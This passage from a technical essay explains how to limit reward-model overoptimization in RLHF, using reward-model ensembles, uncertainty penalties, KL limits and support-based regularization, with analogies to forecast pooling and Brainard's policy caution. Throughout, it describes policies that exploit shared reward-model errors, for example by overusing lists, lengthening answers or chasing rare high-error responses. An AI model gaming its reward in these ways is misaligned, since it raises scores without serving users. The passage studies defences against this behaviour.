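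A change in people's preferences would alter the comparison again. Reweighting would then fit the reward model to outdated choices, and the policy's hidden states would not show that the choices had changed. Fresh labels would show the change, but pooling them with all earlier labels, which worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, would mix data from before and after the break.

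## Averaging reward models and keeping the policy close

Refitting a reward model works best with new human labels, which a developer may not be able to afford. Two other protections need no new labels: averaging the scores of several reward models and limiting how far training moves the policy.

### When averaging forecasts helps

Economists often average forecasts from different models, and the average is frequently more accurate than any single forecast. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, explain part of this success by location shifts that push models in different directions. In one of their simulations, the outcome is

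y = w + z + noise.

One economist forecasts y from w alone and another from z alone, and each knows the current value of their own variable. In the past, w and z have had a correlation of 0.75. Each model's coefficient therefore includes part of the omitted variable's effect, and the coefficient on z is about 2.1 instead of 1.

The mean of z then rises by 1 while the mean of w stays the same, so y rises by 1 on average. The model with w predicts no rise, so its forecast is 1 too low. The model with z predicts a rise of 2.1, so its forecast is 1.1 too high. If the past correlation had been −0.75, the coefficient on z would have been about −0.1, and both forecasts would have been too low.

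| | Average error, correlation 0.75 | Mean squared error | Average error, correlation −0.75 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with w | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.01 | 1.64 |
| Model with z | −1.12 | 2.52 | 1.13 | 2.54 |
| Average of the two | −0.06 | 0.31 | 1.07 | 1.94 |

The average of two forecasts can be far better than either when their errors have opposite signs, but it is worse than the better forecast when the errors have the same sign. Averaging still gives some protection to an economist who can't tell which model is better, because the mean squared error of the average never exceeds the average of the two forecasts' mean squared errors.

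If a break changes the equation for the forecast variable itself after forecasters have published, Hendry and Clements expect most models to fail in the same direction, so averaging doesn't help. They therefore recommend averaging over models that react differently to a break, including differenced and intercept-corrected versions. Weighting models by past accuracy can backfire, since a model may have a good record only because its variables have not shifted yet.

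Averaging can also improve forecasts because their biases offset each other. Hendry and Clements re-examine one of the earliest examples, forecasts of British gas, electricity and water output from 1950 to 1965. On average, a linear trend gave forecasts that were too low and an exponential trend gave ones that were too high. The sum of squared errors was 263 for the linear trend, 84 for the exponential trend, and 79 for a mixture with a 16% weight on the linear trend, chosen with hindsight. Correcting the exponential forecasts for their average past error reduced the sum to 77, and mixing in the corrected linear forecasts then made them worse.

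### Correcting the average

The errors of an average forecast often persist from one period to the next. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) therefore adds half of the last error to the next average forecast, a partial intercept correction. For monthly passenger miles flown in 1953, two forecasting methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188. Averaging their forecasts reduced the error to 150, and correcting the average reduced it to 103.

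They also tested the correction on a survey of American professional forecasters. From 1969 to 2025, excluding 2020–22, it cut the typical error of one-quarter-ahead forecasts by about 15% for unemployment, output and industrial production, but not for inflation. With the pandemic years included, it made the unemployment forecasts 16% worse because it carried the huge errors of 2020 into later forecasts. The correction also used the last quarter's outcome, which forecasters don't know in time. Using the latest error they could have known removed nearly all the gain.

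Liu and Vasnev then simulated 120 periods and changed the persistence of the errors halfway through. The table shows how much the correction changed the mean squared error after the break.

| Break | First 12 periods | Later periods |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' errors become less persistent | +14% | +11% |
| Both models' errors become more persistent | −36% | −45% |
| One model's errors become less persistent | −25% | −33% |

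The correction always did worst just after the break, but it was harmful only when both models' errors became less persistent. Estimating the share of the error to add, instead of fixing it at one half, made the results worse in every case. In the most harmful case, it raised the mean squared error by 35% in the first 12 periods.

Applied to reward scores, this correction would usually cancel in training, so any protection for the policy has to come from the averaging itself.

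### Five reward models instead of one

Several reward models used together are called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five reward models to the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and in one version the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate disagreement among raters. They combined the scores r₁ to r₅ in three ways:

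- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

Using the lowest score protects the policy from an error unless every reward model makes it. The variance penalty discourages responses on which the reward models disagree.

With best-of-n sampling and n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Selecting responses by the ensemble's lowest score, or with a variance penalty, produced no overoptimization. Selecting by the mean produced some when the labels were noisy, since one reward model with a large error can still raise the mean.

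With PPO, the two cautious methods only reduced overoptimization on their own, but they eliminated it when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited the gold score.

These results may look better with the gold model's labels than they would with labels from real people. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied the reward models more. They pretrained five language models from scratch, each with a different random seed, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fitted each model to each task's reward data five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

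The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. The models' scores diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

When best-of-n sampling used an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. Judging the policies trained by reinforcement learning with a separate language model showed more overoptimization.

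The level of a score also matters again if an ensemble uses the lowest score for each response. Each reward model can add a constant to all its scores for a prompt, and these constants cancel if we average the scores but not if we take the lowest. Suppose one reward model gives two responses 2 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 1. The lowest scores are 2 and 1, so the first response is ahead. If the second reward model adds 10 to both of its scores, the lowest scores become 2 and 3, and the second response is ahead. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero. Subtracting each model's score for a common reference response would also remove the constants.

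### Errors that every member shares

Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared weaknesses. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. In one task, summaries became twice as long. In another, where the reward models scored summaries for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. Training against individual reward models led to much the same changes.

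To see how much averaging can achieve, suppose reward model i has the error s + uᵢ. The part s is common to all k members, and the parts uᵢ are independent of it and of one another. The variance of the average error is then

Var(s) + Var(u) / k.

Suppose also that these errors are normally distributed and unrelated to true reward. By the covariance formula in the section on policy-induced breaks, training with strength λ then raises the mean error by λ times this variance. If Var(s) is 0.2, Var(u) is 0.8 and λ is 4, the mean error rises by 4 with one reward model, 1.44 with five and 0.83 with a hundred. Adding more reward models can't bring the increase below 0.8. Subtracting the variance among the models' scores doesn't reduce this remainder, because s is the same in every score and so adds nothing to that variance.

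Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach the same conclusion for the policy that solves the KL-penalized problem exactly. If the reward models' errors average out, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble does as well as one trained on the gold reward. If the reward models share errors, the policy still exploits those errors.

Reward models with the same design are likely to share errors. In the example with quality and length, every linear reward model fitted to unlimited data from the reference policy would learn the same line, so an ensemble of a hundred would give identical scores and still be wrong about long answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest something similar for neural networks, which can give different scores near the boundary between good and bad responses but extrapolate in the same way far from the training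 data.

Hendry and Clements found that averaging fails in this case, when all the models err in the same direction. Their remedy is to combine models that react differently, which suggests mixing reward models with different designs or training data, and varying only the random seed is a weak substitute for that.

### Estimating uncertainty without an ensemble

An ensemble requires several reward models in memory during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead estimate uncertainty from one. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of numbers v, which describes the response, by a list of weights. They estimate the uncertainty in the score as

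b · √(vᵀ M⁻¹ v),

where M summarizes the lists for all the training responses and b sets the confidence level. If v were a single number, M would be roughly the sum of its squares in the training data. A response with v = 3 would then be three times as uncertain as one with v = 1, and four times as much data would halve the uncertainty of both.

Penalizing each response for its own uncertainty can be too cautious. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, one with v = 1 and the other with v = −1. If the weight on v is too high, the reward model overrates one answer and underrates the other by the same amount, so the average score is still right. Separate penalties would lower both scores, even though the weight can't be both too high and too low. Zhang and colleagues look for the single set of plausible weights under which the policy as a whole scores worst relative to a set of reference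 responses. In this example, the penalty is zero if the reference responses also average v = 0.

The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network and a reward that is nearly linear in v. The penalty measures uncertainty due to limited data, so it can miss the errors of a misspecified reward model. In the length example, unlimited data would make M grow without limit and the penalty vanish, but the line would still be wrong.

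### Limits on the policy's movement

A forecaster can't stop the economy from changing, but a developer can keep the policy close to responses that the reward model knows. The KL penalty is the usual way to do this. To choose its coefficient, a developer can use a formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues that predicts the effect of training from the reference policy's responses alone. For any measure f of a response to a given prompt, the change in its average under the optimal policy is

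Cov(f, exp(r/β) / E[exp(r/β)]),

where both the covariance and the average are over reference responses. If f is the score itself, the formula gives the highest gain in score available at that β. If f is a human rating, it predicts the gain in true reward. But when β is low, the prediction depends on the few highest-scoring responses, so the developer would need an enormous sample.

On safety and summarization tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with this theoretical limit. Best-of-n sampling came close to the highest score possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A developer who sets a strict KL limit may therefore get a lower score than a better algorithm could have reached at the same divergence.

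The KL penalty also doesn't depend on where the reward model is accurate. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to penalize only unfamiliar responses. They trained the reward model to predict both the reward and the next token in its training data. A response is "supported" if every token in it could follow the preceding text in that data.

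They tested whether this identifies unreliable scores by comparing responses produced during training with responses from the initial policy. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses were supported, but on 58.1% when they were not. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued.

Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization, changes the value function, which estimates the future reward from choosing each token. The method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the estimates for supported tokens unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that the policy keeps improving until it reaches the highest reward-model score possible with only supported tokens. Because a language model gives every token some probability, "unsupported" in practice has to mean a probability below some small cutoff.

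This lets the policy make an uncommon response much more frequent without a KL penalty, whether the response is good or bad. If the reward model's training data included a few invented citations, as in the earlier example, they would count as supported, and the policy could make them common without penalty. A long answer can also consist entirely of familiar tokens and still be unlike any answer in the data.

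### Rare responses with very large errors

The protection a KL limit gives depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors are normally distributed under the reference policy with variance σ², no policy can raise the mean error by more than √(2σ² · KL). Monteiro Paes and colleagues discuss a bound of this form for the reward, and the same reasoning applies to the error. With σ² = 0.75 and a KL divergence of 0.1, the mean error can rise by at most 0.39.

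The bound fails for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates each by at least 1 point, and the chance that its error exceeds t is 1/t³. The variance is still 0.75. Suppose also that the policy answers as before most of the time, but in a small share δ of cases it chooses only among responses with errors above t. The table shows what this policy can achieve while its KL divergence stays at 0.1.

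| Errors above | Share of answers redirected, δ | Rise in mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.68% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.47% | 70 |

Redirecting an answer increases the KL divergence by only about the logarithm of how rare its replacement is, while the error grows in proportion to t. The score can therefore rise without limit at a fixed KL divergence while true reward does not improve. Even a strong penalty doesn't prevent this. At β = 10, the policy in the last row gains 70 and incurs a penalty of only 1. The χ² divergence used by Tang and colleagues does reflect the change, rising from about 1.3 in the first row to 22 million in the last.

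If true reward has a limited range, a small KL divergence still limits how far it can fall, but the developer no longer has any assurance that a higher score means a better policy. The example is also extreme, since the last row requires responses that the reference policy gives once in a trillion times. A training run would be unlikely to find them directly, though it could approach them in steps. Capping the reward, as the logistic reward does, prevents unlimited scores.

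### Doing less when the effect is uncertain

Keeping the policy close has a parallel in economic policy. In 1967, the economist William Brainard worked out how a policymaker should act when unsure how strongly a policy works. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by G points, and each point on its interest rate lowers inflation by k points. The bank knows only that k has a mean of k̄ and a variance of s². If it raises the rate by u, its expected squared miss is

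(G − k̄u)² + s²u²,

plus the variance of any unrelated shocks. This is smallest when

u = k̄G / (k̄² + s²).

If G is 2, k̄ is 1 and the bank is certain of k, it should raise the rate by 2 points. It should raise the rate by 1.6 points if s² = 0.25, and by 1 point if s² = 1. When s² = 1, raising the rate by 2 points would give an expected squared miss of 4, while raising it by 1 point would give 2.

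The unrelated shocks don't appear in the formula for u. Uncertainty about the level of inflation makes the outcome less predictable but doesn't change what the bank should do, whereas uncertainty about the slope does. Level and ranking errors in a reward model differ in a similar way. If the shocks are related to k, however, the bank may need to do more than the formula implies.

A developer can build Brainard's caution into policy training by charging for disagreement about slopes. In the example with quality and length, suppose the members of an ensemble agree that the slope on quality is 1, but their slopes on length have a mean of k̄ and a variance of s². The developer subtracts c/2 times the variance of the policy's average score across members, in addition to the KL penalty. The best mean length is then

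k̄ / (1/λ + c · s²).

With k̄ = 1, λ = 4, c = 1 and s² = 0.25, mean length is 2 instead of 4, and quality still rises to 4. A stronger KL penalty could also have held length at 2, but it would have held quality at 2 too, whereas Brainard's rule reduces only the changes whose effects are uncertain.

The parallel holds only if the ensemble's disagreement is a fair measure of its error. Brainard's central bank knows how uncertain it is, and its estimate of k is right on average. But the members of an ensemble may all overrate the same feature. If the linear reward models in this example all learned the same line, s² would be zero and length would go to 4 again.

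The central bank and the developer also have different goals. A central bank can miss its inflation target by doing too much, so uncertainty about k hurts it even if it is indifferent to risk. A developer who wants the highest expected reward would ignore the variance, so the value of c depends on how much risk the developer chooses to accept. Caution also can't correct a slope with the wrong sign. Beyond a length of 2, the policy in this example should write shorter answers, but Brainard's formula applied to a positive estimate would still make it lengthen them, only by less.
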